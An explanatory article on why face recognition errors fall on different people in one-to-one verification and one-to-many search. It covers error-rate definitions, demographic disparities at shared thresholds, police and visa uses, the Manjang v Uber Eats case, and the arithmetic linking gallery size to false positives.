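# Why the same face recognition model harms different people in verification and in search

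## Face comparison, verification and search

Face recognition is the automated comparison of photographs of faces to establish whether they show the same person. It is used to unlock phones, open border gates, catch people who apply for a second driving licence under another name, and give police investigators names to follow up. These uses fall into two tasks. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, a system compares two photographs, usually to check an identity that somebody has claimed. A border gate does this when it compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. In search, or one-to-many identification, a system compares one face with many stored faces to find out who the person is, or whether their face is stored at all. The same model can do both tasks, but its error rates differ between them, and its errors affect different people.

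### From a face to a score

The software first finds the face in an image and aligns it. A neural network then converts the face into a feature vector (also called a "template" or "embedding"), a list of numbers that encodes the person's identity. Developers train the network on photographs labelled by identity, but *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that the trained network has no built-in representation of any particular person. It is a general feature extractor, and in use it mostly processes people who were not in the training images. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that tests developers' face recognition software and publishes the results.

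A second component, the comparator, takes two feature vectors and produces a similarity score. This step is usually simple. ArcFace, an open-source model that Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, used in their experiments, produces 512 numbers per face, and the comparison rests on the cosine of the angle between two such vectors *a* and *b*:

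cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge.

Different face recognition algorithms score similarity on different scales. Grother (2026), in the talk *Face Recognition*, gave several algorithms the same two pictures of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia scored the pair at 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored it at 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people would score so high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC failed to match the pair, even though its score of 0.562 was higher than Paravision's. Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, warn that scores are "not percentage matches", so a score of 0.82 does not mean an 82% chance that two photos show the same person.

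The system declares a match if the score is at or above a threshold, and no match if it is below. The system's owner sets the threshold, often on the supplier's recommendation, and the same value normally applies to everyone. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), this is because a deployed system usually cannot reconfigure itself according to who is in the photo.

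### Errors in verification

A false match occurs when images of two different people score at or above the threshold. A false non-match occurs when two images of one person score below it. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that end in a false match, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that end in a false non-match.

Ten invented scores show how lowering one error rate can raise the other. Suppose five same-person comparisons score 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.66 and 0.52, and five different-person comparisons score 0.61, 0.48, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.50, every same-person pair passes, but so does the different-person pair at 0.61, so FNMR is 0 and FMR is one in five. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false match but rejects the same-person pair at 0.52, so FMR is 0 and FNMR is one in five. No threshold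 removes both errors, because the different-person pair at 0.61 scores higher than the same-person pair at 0.52.

An FNMR therefore means little without its FMR. Real systems work at far lower false match rates than the toy one, typically between one in a hundred and one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* follows the convention of reporting both rates, giving one company's FNMR on border photos as 1.08% at an FMR of one in a million.

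FMR also depends on which strangers the tester compares. Testers used to pair people at random, which produces many easy cases, such as a young man against an elderly woman. Grother and colleagues call this inappropriate because it understates how often false matches occur in use. They cite a Department of Homeland Security study in which pairing people by age, sex and race raised FMR a hundredfold. NIST's demographic tests now pair people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

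### Errors in search

The image that an operator submits to a search is the probe, and the stored images, such as a police watchlist or a database of custody photos, are the gallery. In principle, the software compares the probe with every gallery entry, sorts the entries by similarity score and returns the most similar ones in order as a candidate list. A search is mated if the person in the probe is in the gallery and non-mated if not. The two kinds of search can go wrong in different ways, and testers measure them separately.

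| Rate | What the tester counts | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False match rate (FMR) | Comparisons of different people that score at or above the threshold | 3 of 10,000 comparisons: 0.03% |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Comparisons of one person with themselves that score below the threshold | 20 of 1,000 comparisons: 2% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Non-mated searches that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold | 10 of 500 searches: 2% |
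| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Mated searches that return the right person | 380 of 400 searches: 95% |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Mated searches that fail to return the right person | 20 of 400 searches: 5% |

FMR is measured per comparison, while FPIR is measured per search. One non-mated search of a gallery of 100,000 faces can involve 100,000 comparisons, each of which could produce a false match, so an FPIR of 2% and an FMR of 2% describe very different systems. A search that returns four wrong people counts only once toward FPIR. As in verification, raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, so FPIR falls and FNIR rises.

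FNIR figures also need their search conditions stated. The lowest FNIR recorded in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) was 0.038%, or 58 misses in 154,549 mated searches of a gallery of 640,000 people. A search counted as a hit if the right person appeared anywhere among the top 50 candidates, whatever the score. A system that returns only high-scoring candidates would miss more. NIST prefers to report misses instead of hits because a fall in the hit rate (TPIR) from 98.5% to 97% looks slight but means twice as many misses.

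A search can be a series of one-to-one comparisons, but some developers index the gallery so that the software can skip most of them, and some adjust each score using the other scores from the same search. A score from such a system depends on who else is in the gallery, so NIST advises evaluating search separately instead of assuming that verification results apply to it.

### Three forms of search

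Some searches replace an identity check, a use NIST calls positive identification. A member enters a gym, or a passenger boards a cruise ship, by showing only their face. The person implicitly claims to be in the gallery, and the claim is nearly always true, so the correct result is usually one name. The operator sets a high threshold to keep impostors out, and staff step in only when the system rejects someone.

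In negative identification, the implicit claim is instead that the person is *not* in the gallery. For example, a casino checks visitors against a list of barred gamblers, or a licensing office checks whether an applicant already holds a licence under another name. Most searches are non-mated, so the correct result is usually an empty list. The threshold is again high, this time to limit false alarms, and a member of staff reviews each alarm.

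In an investigation, a detective has a photo from a crime scene and wants leads, with no claimed identity to check. The operator asks for a fixed number of candidates, say 50, and sets the threshold to zero. If the person in the photo is not in the gallery, the software returns 50 wrong people. Its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is therefore always 100%, for every demographic group, and the people who review the list determine whether a false positive goes any further. NIST's slides give an example in which a search with one probe photo produces eight candidates, with scores running from 3.142 and 2.998 down to 0.016. An investigative system passes all eight to a reviewer, whereas the same search with a threshold of 3.0 returns only the first.

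These settings can overlap. Grother describes an investigative tool from the face search company Clearview AI that does use a threshold, but the investigator can lower it. In his example, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing. If the investigator lowers the threshold to 42, two leads appear, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8.

### Differences in scores and differences in outcomes

A model can produce systematically different scores for different groups of people. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that ArcFace tended to score photos of two different women higher than photos of two different men, and two photos of the same woman lower than two photos of the same man. Both differences appeared among Caucasian, African-American and Asian people.

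The survey *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020) sets out two terms from Howard and colleagues. "Differential performance" is a gap between groups' score distributions, and "differential outcomes" are gaps between their error rates at a particular threshold. Differential performance need not lead to differential outcomes. Suppose the highest different-person score is 0.30 in one group and 0.40 in another. At a threshold of 0.50, neither group has false matches. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 produces false matches only in the second group, even though the model and its scores have not changed.

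Whether a study detects a difference in outcomes depends on how it sets the threshold. Researchers commonly fix one false match rate, find the threshold that yields it in each group, and compare the groups' false non-match rates at those thresholds. This makes the false match rates equal by construction, but a deployed system uses one threshold for everyone, and at that threshold the groups' false match rates may be far from equal.

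Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019) showed in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* that comparing groups at separate thresholds can hide a consistent difference between them. They ran four face matchers on police mugshots of 10,350 African-American and 2,769 Caucasian people. With all four, pairs of African-American faces scored higher, whether the photos showed different people or the same person. At any single threshold in the operational range, African-American people therefore had more false matches and fewer false non-matches. But when the researchers set a separate threshold for each group, at a false match rate of one in 10,000, two matchers looked better for Caucasian people and two looked better for African-American people.

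Nor does the gap require a model that is worse at telling one group's faces apart. A common measure of how well a model separates same-person scores from different-person scores is

*d′* = |*μ*<sub>G</sub> − *μ*<sub>I</sub>| / √((*σ*<sub>G</sub>² + *σ*<sub>I</sub>²) / 2)

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, G marks same-person ("genuine") comparisons and I marks different-person ("impostor") ones. For one of the four matchers Krishnapriya and colleagues calculated a *d′* of 6.69 for African-American and 6.59 for Caucasian faces. The measure assumes bell-shaped distributions, which these only roughly were, but on this evidence the model separated both groups about equally well. A single threshold still cut the two sets of scores in different places.

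The ranking of groups can change in the same way. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023), the *d′* values implied that, if each group had its own threshold, accuracy would be highest for African-American men, followed by Caucasian men, African-American women and Caucasian women. At one shared threshold, Caucasian men had the lowest false match rate and African-American women had the highest.

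Grother and colleagues say that most academic studies make this mistake, and they ask for both error rates to be reported for each group at the threshold in use. NIST's tables come close to that. For false matches, *FRTE Demographics* sets one threshold per algorithm, at an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000, and lists how far each group departs from that rate. Another approach is to change the scores. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (2024) notes that one threshold suits every group only if their scores follow similar distributions, and tests ways of rescaling each score *s* to (*s* − *μ*) / *σ* to bring the distributions together.

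### Recognition and classification

In public debate about biased face recognition, people often cite research on a different technology. In a well-known study, Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photos of officials from three African and three Nordic countries and found that the software was least accurate for darker-skinned women. The study did not test face recognition, and its photo collection could not have supported such a test, but The New York Times covered it under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy".

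A classifier assigns one image to a category that its developers chose in advance. Recognition measures the similarity between two images, so the age, sex and ethnicity of both people can affect the result. The two also make different errors, and how often a classifier misjudges people's sex does not show how often a recognition model mistakes one person for another.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether sex classification errors and face matching errors occur together. They ran three sex classifiers and two face matchers on a large set of mugshots. When the classifier had mislabelled one of two different people, the pair tended to score lower than average, which makes a false match less likely. Pairs in which it had mislabelled both people scored higher, but these were rare. People whose photos received a mix of right and wrong labels were harder to match with themselves, which makes a false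 non-match more likely. The two kinds of error are therefore related, but a classifier's frequent errors on a group do not lead to more false matches for that group. Grother and colleagues still take the classification studies as a warning that demographic effects in face software can be large and that developers differ widely.

Age estimation is also a separate task, and NIST tests it in its own programme. Grother and colleagues give the example of a shop that asks for identification from anyone who looks under 25. The error that matters there is estimating a 17-year-old's age as 25 or older, which can happen without the software mistaking anyone for another person.

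## Who is harmed by each error

A system's error rates do not settle how much harm it does. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An error rate is a count of events, divided by the number of occasions on which they could have happened.
2. The harm from an event depends on what somebody does next, and to whom.
3. Verification and the various forms of search differ in both respects.
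4. Therefore, two deployments of one model can have equal error rates and do unequal harm.

The same model can harm different people in verification and in search, but it doesn't always do so. A system that makes no errors in a particular use causes no such harm, and some systems come close to that on good photos. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tests face recognition software for the police. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, over a range of thresholds, the algorithm made no errors in mated or non-mated searches of about 180,000 images. The laboratory judged it equitable at those settings. However, most of the test photos were sharp and well posed, and the photos that police search with vary in quality.

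### From events to people

It is close to true by definition that an error rate counts events. This matters because several of the events can happen to one person. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers used video of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. They ran the video against a gallery that did not include the volunteers, so every alert was false. At one threshold there were seven alerts, an FPIR of 0.17%, and all seven fell on three people. At a lower threshold, 48 alerts fell on 27 people. The average of 0.17% is a poor guide to the risk for those three people, and also for the other 398. (The gallery held 180,000 images, far more than a police watchlist, which made errors easier to observe.)

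FPIR also doesn't measure how many people a single search affects. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of Cognitec software, therefore also uses selectivity, the average number of candidates above the threshold in a non-mated search. If each candidate is a possible suspect, selectivity is closer than FPIR to a count of the people affected.

The laboratory's own test of fairness includes the premise about harm, since a difference in error rates between groups does not count against a system if it is "inconsequential for the data subject" in actual use. Some harm may occur even without further action, because people may mind having their faces searched at all. But this harm comes from searching itself rather than from errors, since correct searches cause it too.

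The evidence that uses differ comes from looking at them one by one.

| Use | Who bears a false positive | Who loses from a false negative | Who may gain from a false negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | The system owner and the person impersonated | The genuine user | Usually nobody |
| Live police search | The passer-by, and the listed person wrongly logged as present | The police, and anyone they were trying to protect | A wanted person who walks past |
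| Operator-initiated police search | The person photographed | The police | A person hiding their identity |
| Retrospective police search | People in the gallery who resemble the person in the probe | The police and the victim of the crime | The offender |
| Duplicate check for a visa or licence | An honest applicant | The issuing authority | An applicant with a second identity |

### Verification

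A false negative in verification rejects someone who is telling the truth about their identity. Their phone stays locked, or they wait at the border while an officer checks their passport. A false positive lets an impostor through. Grother and colleagues describe this as a security concern for the system owner, which is apt when the system guards a building but leaves out the person impersonated. In one of their examples, a system authorises the release of a prescription drug. A false positive there could let a stranger collect the drug and leave the collection on the real patient's record.

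How much each error matters also depends on how often impostors try to gain access. Grother and colleagues note that in some systems impostors almost never try, so only the false negative rate matters there.

In the mugshot tests by Krishnapriya and colleagues, African-American people had more false matches and fewer false non-matches at a shared threshold. In verification, such as unlocking a phone, members of such a group are less protected against impostors who resemble them, but the system rejects them less often. In a live police search, the same tendency toward false matches causes more false alerts, and officers may wrongly stop more of them.

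Some one-to-many searches harm much the same people as verification does, so the number of comparisons does not by itself determine who is harmed by an error. When a gym identifies members by face alone, a false negative keeps a paying member out, and a false positive admits an outsider or records a visit under the wrong name.

### Three kinds of police search

British police use face recognition in three ways. In live search, software compares faces in a camera feed with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. In operator-initiated search, an officer photographs somebody with a mobile device and searches a database on the spot. In retrospective search, police search a database after an event, using an image of an unknown person. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested an NEC algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South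 Wales Police used for all three.

For live search, the National Physical Laboratory distinguishes three classes of people. The largest class is usually people who walk past the camera and are not on the watchlist. Their main concern is a false alert, because it may lead an officer to approach them. The laboratory concentrates on this class and says false alerts generally matter more to the people concerned than missed identifications do.

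People on the watchlist who walk past may have a complaint about fairness even when the system identifies them correctly. If it recognises one group more reliably than another, a wanted person from that group is more likely to be caught than an equally wanted person from the other. Missing people whom the police want to help would be worse off in the less reliably recognised group, because they would be less likely to be found.

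The remaining group is people on the watchlist who were not at the scene. A false alert can log them as present, which could matter to someone whose bail conditions bar them from the area, for example. This can happen without an officer ever speaking to them. Every false alert therefore involves two people, the passer-by and the person whose watchlist photo they resemble. FPIR is usually broken down by the characteristics of the passers-by, so it does not show which people on the watchlist are falsely matched.

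In operator-initiated search, a false positive can harm the person the officer photographs. The National Physical Laboratory assumed that the software would return up to six candidates and that the officer would decide whether any was correct. A wrong decision may lead to further action against the person photographed. If the software misses a correct match, the officer treats the person as somebody with no photo on file, which does that person little harm. Because the person is present, they can dispute a match, and the officer can retake a poor photo.

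In retrospective search, a false match affects different people than it does in verification. The National Physical Laboratory states in its Cognitec report that a false match does not directly affect the unknown person in the probe. It may affect people in the gallery, who can end up on a candidate list and become potential suspects. They need not have been anywhere near the crime. It is enough that the police once photographed them and that they resemble the person in the probe. The consequences can include wrongful arrest. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

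Who is wrongly listed as a candidate also depends on whom the police search for. Candidates tend to share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the probe, and the laboratory calculated that the mix of probes can affect the mix of candidates more than the algorithm's bias does. If police search for young men more often than for older women, more young men in the gallery will appear on candidate lists by mistake.

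An investigative search with no threshold can produce both a miss and false leads, because it returns a full list even when it misses the right person. The laboratory's Idemia report says that a missed recognition has no impact on people in the gallery, but this is true only if a threshold leaves the list empty.

### Duplicate checks as a hard case

A duplicate check for a visa or licence is a search, though it can look like verification to the applicant, who hands over a photo and a name. The authority compares the photo with those of everyone who has applied before, and an honest applicant may happen to resemble one of them.

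A false positive in a search for visa or passport fraud first harms the applicant. Like a retrospective police search, this search is one-to-many and takes place in an office after the photo was taken, but the authority already knows who submitted the probe and has a decision to make about them. Grother and colleagues warn that such false positives could lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation. The other person in the match may also be harmed, since an official who believes that two records belong to one person has reason to doubt both.

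Another photo is unlikely to help an applicant who has a lookalike in the files, because the two will still look alike in a sharper picture. The applicant needs evidence that they are different people, such as fingerprints or records that place them in different countries at the same time. A traveller rejected at a border gate, by contrast, may have blinked or stood in poor light, which a better photo can fix.

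When an authority searches a gallery to detect fraud by applicants, a false negative benefits the fraudulent applicant and harms the authority. Grother and colleagues point out that a higher false negative rate helps people in such a gallery who want to go undetected. In verification, the same higher rate would burden honest users. A table that ranks demographic groups by false negative rate therefore cannot show which group is worse off unless it specifies how the model is used.

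### When a second attempt does not help

Grother and colleagues treat a false negative in verification as an inconvenience that users can usually remedy by trying again. That is reasonable for a phone, which also accepts a passcode. But trying again is a remedy only if the cause of the failure has gone by the second attempt and the first failure has no lasting effect.

Suppose 1,000 people use a gate with an FNMR of 2%. If failures are random, an average of 20 people fail the first time and 0.4 of them fail again when they retry. If the failures instead come from 20 people whose passport photos are badly out of date, all 20 fail again. The FNMR is 2% in both cases, but retrying helps only when the failures are random.

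Failures can also accumulate. The food delivery service Uber Eats requires its couriers to take selfies, which it compares with the photo on their own account. This is a one-to-one check. Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), a preliminary judgment in a discrimination claim, sets out the company's account of the rules in 2021. A courier with one recorded verification failure lost access to the app after any later one, unless they appealed successfully. Suppose that each check independently has a 1% chance of a recorded failure, a figure invented for illustration. Over 43 checks, the chance of at least two failures is

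1 − 0.99<sup>43</sup> − 43 × 0.01 × 0.99<sup>42</sup> ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. Forty-three is the number of checks that Uber says the claimant, Pa Edrissa Manjang, completed in less than eight months.

Manjang, who is black and of African descent, began working for Uber Eats in November 2019. On 30 April 2021, the company emailed him that it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Later that night, it told him he had failed a face check. He denied sharing the account, wrote that the algorithm was probably racist, and asked for a human to look at his photos. The next day, Uber confirmed its decision, citing continued mismatches.

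In the tribunal, Uber gave a different explanation. It said that Manjang had chosen computer review for 36 of the 43 checks and passed all 36. Human reviewers had handled the other seven and rejected one selfie, on 1 December 2020. Uber then asked him to register a substitute courier, and recorded a verification failure when he did not. In late April 2021, four login attempts came from places and at times that suggested more than one user, which triggered the suspension. Uber restored his account on 16 September 2021, after four and a half months, without sending him a message about it. Staff later recovered the rejected selfie and found that it was dark but probably showed him.

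The judge refused to dismiss the claim. Uber's log of the checks was "only one piece of the puzzle", and the tribunal had no documentary evidence of the unusual logins. Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023) confirmed most of that decision and also records a dispute about what the log covers. Manjang's lawyers argued that Uber's system had separate stages for triggering a check, detecting a face and recognising it, and that the log was incomplete. Uber's witness said that if a selfie was unclear, no check took place and the courier was not penalised. If so, a courier could have to retake selfies repeatedly without any recorded failure.

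BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the parties settled in March 2024, before a final hearing, so no tribunal decided whether the software was biased. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which helped fund the claim, says that Manjang lost access after a failed recognition check and an automated process, but Uber attributed the only failure recorded in its log to people.

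The case is therefore weak evidence about the model's error rate, but better evidence of how a failed identity check can harm someone. According to Uber's log, Manjang passed all of his many checks after December, yet the old failure stayed on his file. Uber said it reopened the account because it could no longer confirm that failure, which suggests the failure had counted against him.

### Consent and remedy

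People who use verification generally know that a comparison is happening, and often start it themselves. They may still have little choice. Uber's couriers could choose between a computer and human reviewers, but they could not work without submitting a photo. An impersonated person has no say in the comparison and may learn of it only when something goes missing.

People have even less choice about police searches. Live search is overt, so passers-by can in principle know about it, but they would have to take another route to avoid it. People in a custody-photo gallery did not volunteer their pictures. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the UK's Police National Database contains more than 19 million custody photos. Computer Weekly reports that one official review put the number held unlawfully in the hundreds of thousands,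 while Fraser Sampson, then biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, estimated in February 2023 that there were "probably several million". A search can therefore falsely match someone whose photo the police had no right to keep.

The people affected also differ in whether they find out. A traveller rejected by a border gate knows at once, as does a passer-by stopped by an officer. A visa applicant may learn of a false match when the authority questions or refuses them. But a person who appears on a candidate list may never know, particularly if an officer investigates them and takes no further action. A person on a watchlist may also never know that a live system wrongly logged them as present.

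A person in the gallery has little chance of learning that a system is biased if even the regulator does not know. The National Physical Laboratory found bias in the Cognitec software that UK police forces used for retrospective searches of the national database. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued in December, says that the data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

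This makes it hard to interpret a lack of complaints. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence of adverse impact in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design". The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation*, published with the laboratory's results, was more confident that police training and procedures protect the public, and announced an inspection by the police inspectorate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays The Guardian's coverage, the inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on search results and taken inappropriate action, so the effects of errors had not always been limited to the candidate list.

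Errors are easiest to contest for people who are present and can prove their identity. Someone an officer stops after a false alert can show a driving licence. A suspect identified through a retrospective search may have to establish where they were weeks earlier, and an applicant flagged by a duplicate check has to explain why they look like a stranger. Manjang only had to show that he was who he claimed to be, but he still needed a lawsuit, funded by the EHRC and a trade union, to learn Uber's reasons. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* quotes the EHRC's chair, Baroness Falkner, as saying that he had no "clear and effective route to challenge the technology".

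The people who choose a system's settings may have different interests from the people its errors harm. Wilding and Boffey report that UK police forces successfully lobbied to use a version of the national search system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The extra names gave investigators useful leads but put the people wrongly named at risk of becoming suspects.

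## How false matches grow with the number of people searched

When a camera system compares a passer-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people, the passer-by has 10,000 chances of being mistaken for somebody else, while a traveller at a border gate is compared only once. At the same threshold, a model therefore tends to produce far more false positives in search than in verification. The increase depends on how many people are in the database, who they are and whom the operator searches for.

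### From one comparison to a whole gallery

Suppose that a non-mated search compares the probe with each of the *N* faces in the gallery, and that every comparison has the same probability, FMR, of ending in a false match. The probability that a single comparison avoids a false match is 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all *N* avoid one is (1 − FMR)<sup>*N*</sup>. In every other case the search returns at least one wrong person, so

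FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)<sup>*N*</sup>

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from 2022, calls this the binomial model and gives a simpler version for high thresholds, where FMR is much smaller than 1/*N*:

FPIR ≈ *N* × FMR

Multiplying out the power gives 1 − *N* × FMR plus terms in FMR² and higher powers. Dropping those later terms, which are negligible as long as *N* × FMR is well below 1, gives the simpler version. For a model with an FMR of one in a million, the two versions compare as follows.

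| Gallery size (*N*) | *N* × FMR | FPIR from the full formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.995% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

In the last two rows, *N* × FMR fails as an approximate probability, but it is still the average number of false matches per non-mated search, or selectivity. This average is correct whether or not the comparisons are independent.

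By the same approximation, a search system needs an FMR of FPIR / *N*. Grother and colleagues write that access control systems typically aim for an FMR between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, while search galleries often hold tens or hundreds of millions of people. Keeping FPIR at 1% in a gallery of only one million requires an FMR of one in 100 million. If an operator copied a threshold from a door-entry system with an FMR of one in 100,000, each non-mated search of that gallery would return an average of ten false matches.

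Larger galleries produce more false matches even when the software uses an index to skip most comparisons, because it still looks for the most similar faces, which are the most likely to produce a false match. Mated searches, where the person is in the gallery, can also produce false matches, since the algorithm must give a low score to every entry except the right one.

Real comparisons are not fully independent. A poor probe can resemble many people. Grother shows a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels that scores highly against a photo of somebody else. Suppose a system makes 100 false matches in 10,000 searches. FPIR is 1% if the matches fall on 100 different passers-by, but 0.1% if ten blurred faces produce ten matches each. This clustering makes the true FPIR lower than the formula predicts.

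The other assumption, that every comparison carries the same risk, fails for relatives. Grother and colleagues say that identical twins cause false positives at every practical threshold. According to Grother's talk, 0.7% of Americans are identical twins. If a gallery held 3% of the population, and twins were no more likely than other people to be in it, about one non-mated search in 4,800 would be for someone whose identical twin was enrolled.

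Grother and colleagues found such a limit when they searched US mugshots, which they estimate cover a few percent of the country's adults. When they raised one algorithm's threshold until its false positive identification rate (FPIR) fell to one in 10,000, it missed half of the searched people who were in the gallery. They attribute this to high-scoring photos of other people, likely including twins and siblings.

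### One model at a gate and at a camera

A border agency might install a model in an e-gate, set to a threshold that gives an FMR of one in a million and an FNMR of 0.5%. If 10,000 genuine travellers use the gate, each needs one comparison, and the gate wrongly rejects about 50 of them. It makes no false matches, because nobody is using another person's passport. Even if 10,000 impostors tried, the expected number to get through would be 0.01.

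A police force uses the same model at the same threshold to check 10,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 people. None of the passers-by is on the list. The system makes 100 million comparisons and raises about 100 false alerts.

| | E-gate | Watchlist camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People checked | 10,000 genuine travellers | 10,000 unlisted passers-by |
| Comparisons | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
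| False rejections | About 50 | None possible |
| False alerts | None possible | About 100 |

Different error rates affect the two groups. If the developer halved FNMR, 25 fewer travellers would be wrongly rejected and nothing would change for the passers-by. Halving FMR would spare 50 passers-by a false match but would not help any travellers.

False matches also put the people on the watchlist at risk. If *P* non-mated searches are run against a watchlist of *N* people, the expected number of false matches is *P* × *N* × FMR. This is *N* × FMR for each person searched and *P* × FMR for each person enrolled. A longer watchlist therefore increases the risk to each person searched but not to each person already on the list, whose risk increases with the number of searches.

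This matters in retrospective police searches, where a false match affects someone in the gallery. If a force ran 100,000 non-mated searches a year with this model and threshold, each enrolled person would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match that year, whether the gallery held ten thousand people or ten million.

An investigative search with no threshold returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, however large the gallery is. As the gallery grows, an average enrolled person is therefore less likely to appear on the list, but the people who do appear look more like the person in the probe. NIST's *Candidate list score magnitudes by sex and race* (2019) plots the typical scores at each place on the candidate list for galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people. It explains that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores because they contain more similar people.

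### Galleries with more than one group

So far, FMR has been a single number. For faces it is usually much higher between people of the same sex, age group and ethnicity, and NIST's note extends the formula to deal with this. Let FMR<sub>*ij*</sub> be the false match rate when the probe shows someone from group *i* and the gallery photo shows someone from group *j*, and let *n<sub>j</sub>* be the number of people from group *j* in the gallery. Then

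FPIR<sub>*i*</sub> = 1 − ∏<sub>*j*</sub> (1 − FMR<sub>*ij*</sub>)<sup>*n<sub>j</sub>*</sup> ≈ ∑<sub>*j*</sub> FMR<sub>*ij*</sub> × *n<sub>j</sub>*

The sum approximates a group's FPIR well when every FMR<sub>*ij*</sub> is much smaller than 1/*n<sub>j</sub>*. Each term is the group's false match rate against one gallery group, multiplied by the size of that gallery group.

Consider two groups, A and B. FMR is one in 1,000,000 between two people from A, one in 100,000 between two people from B, and one in 10,000,000 between a person from A and a person from B. The gallery holds 10,000 people. If half are from B, a search for someone from B has an FPIR of

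5,000 × 0.00001 + 5,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.0505

or 5.05%. The same calculation for A gives 0.55%, so B's rate is about nine times A's. The next table repeats it for other galleries.

| Gallery of 10,000 | FPIR for A | FPIR for B | B's rate divided by A's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.55% | 5.05% | 9 |
| 10% A, 90% B | 0.19% | 9.01% | 47 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.91% | 1.09% | 1.2 |

(The full formula gives 45 instead of 47 in the middle row, because B's rate there is high enough for the approximation to overshoot.)

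In a one-to-one test, B's false match rate is always ten times A's. In search, the operator can make the gap 47-fold or nearly eliminate it by changing who is in the gallery. If B made up less than one-twelfth of the gallery, people from A would have the higher FPIR, even though the model is far worse at telling people from B apart.

The effect depends on the difference between same-group and cross-group false match rates. According to NIST's note, FMR for fingerprints and irises is widely thought to be about the same for any two people. Every group then has an FPIR of *N* × FMR, whatever the make-up of the gallery. This does not hold for faces because genes partly determine their appearance, whereas the iris features that recognition software uses appear not to be inherited. However, cross-group rates for faces are not always small. NIST points to significant false match rates between male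 and female faces in the teenage years, so counting only same-sex matches would understate teenagers' risk.

### The watchlist imbalance effect

Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, tested whether real searches behave this way. They took photos from MORPH, a public dataset created for research on ageing, and kept those that roughly met passport standards. Removing twins, duplicates and mislabelled images left about 13,000 people. They ran ArcFace on galleries of various sizes, in which the sexes were balanced or one sex made up 75% or 90% of the people, and measured how often searches for women and for men produced a false positive.

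In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were almost four times as frequent between two women as between two men, and about a tenth as frequent between a woman and a man as between two men. Putting these rounded ratios (4, 1 and 0.1) into NIST's sum gives a rough prediction for each gallery, which the table compares with the actual result.

| Gallery | Predicted ratio of women's FPIR to men's | Result of the experiment |
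| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 3.7 | Women's rate higher |
| 75% women | 9 | Women's rate much higher |
| 90% women | 19 | Women's rate much higher |
| 75% men | 1.4 | Rates nearly identical |
| 90% men | 0.5 | Men's rate higher |

Drozdowski and colleagues' fuller calculation somewhat overestimated the false positive rates, as one would expect if false matches cluster, but predicted the ratio between the sexes very closely. The experiment covers one open-source model, one set of good photos and two groups, in galleries far smaller than a national police database. Still, the results follow the arithmetic closely enough that a similar effect is likely in any software that searches by making separate comparisons.

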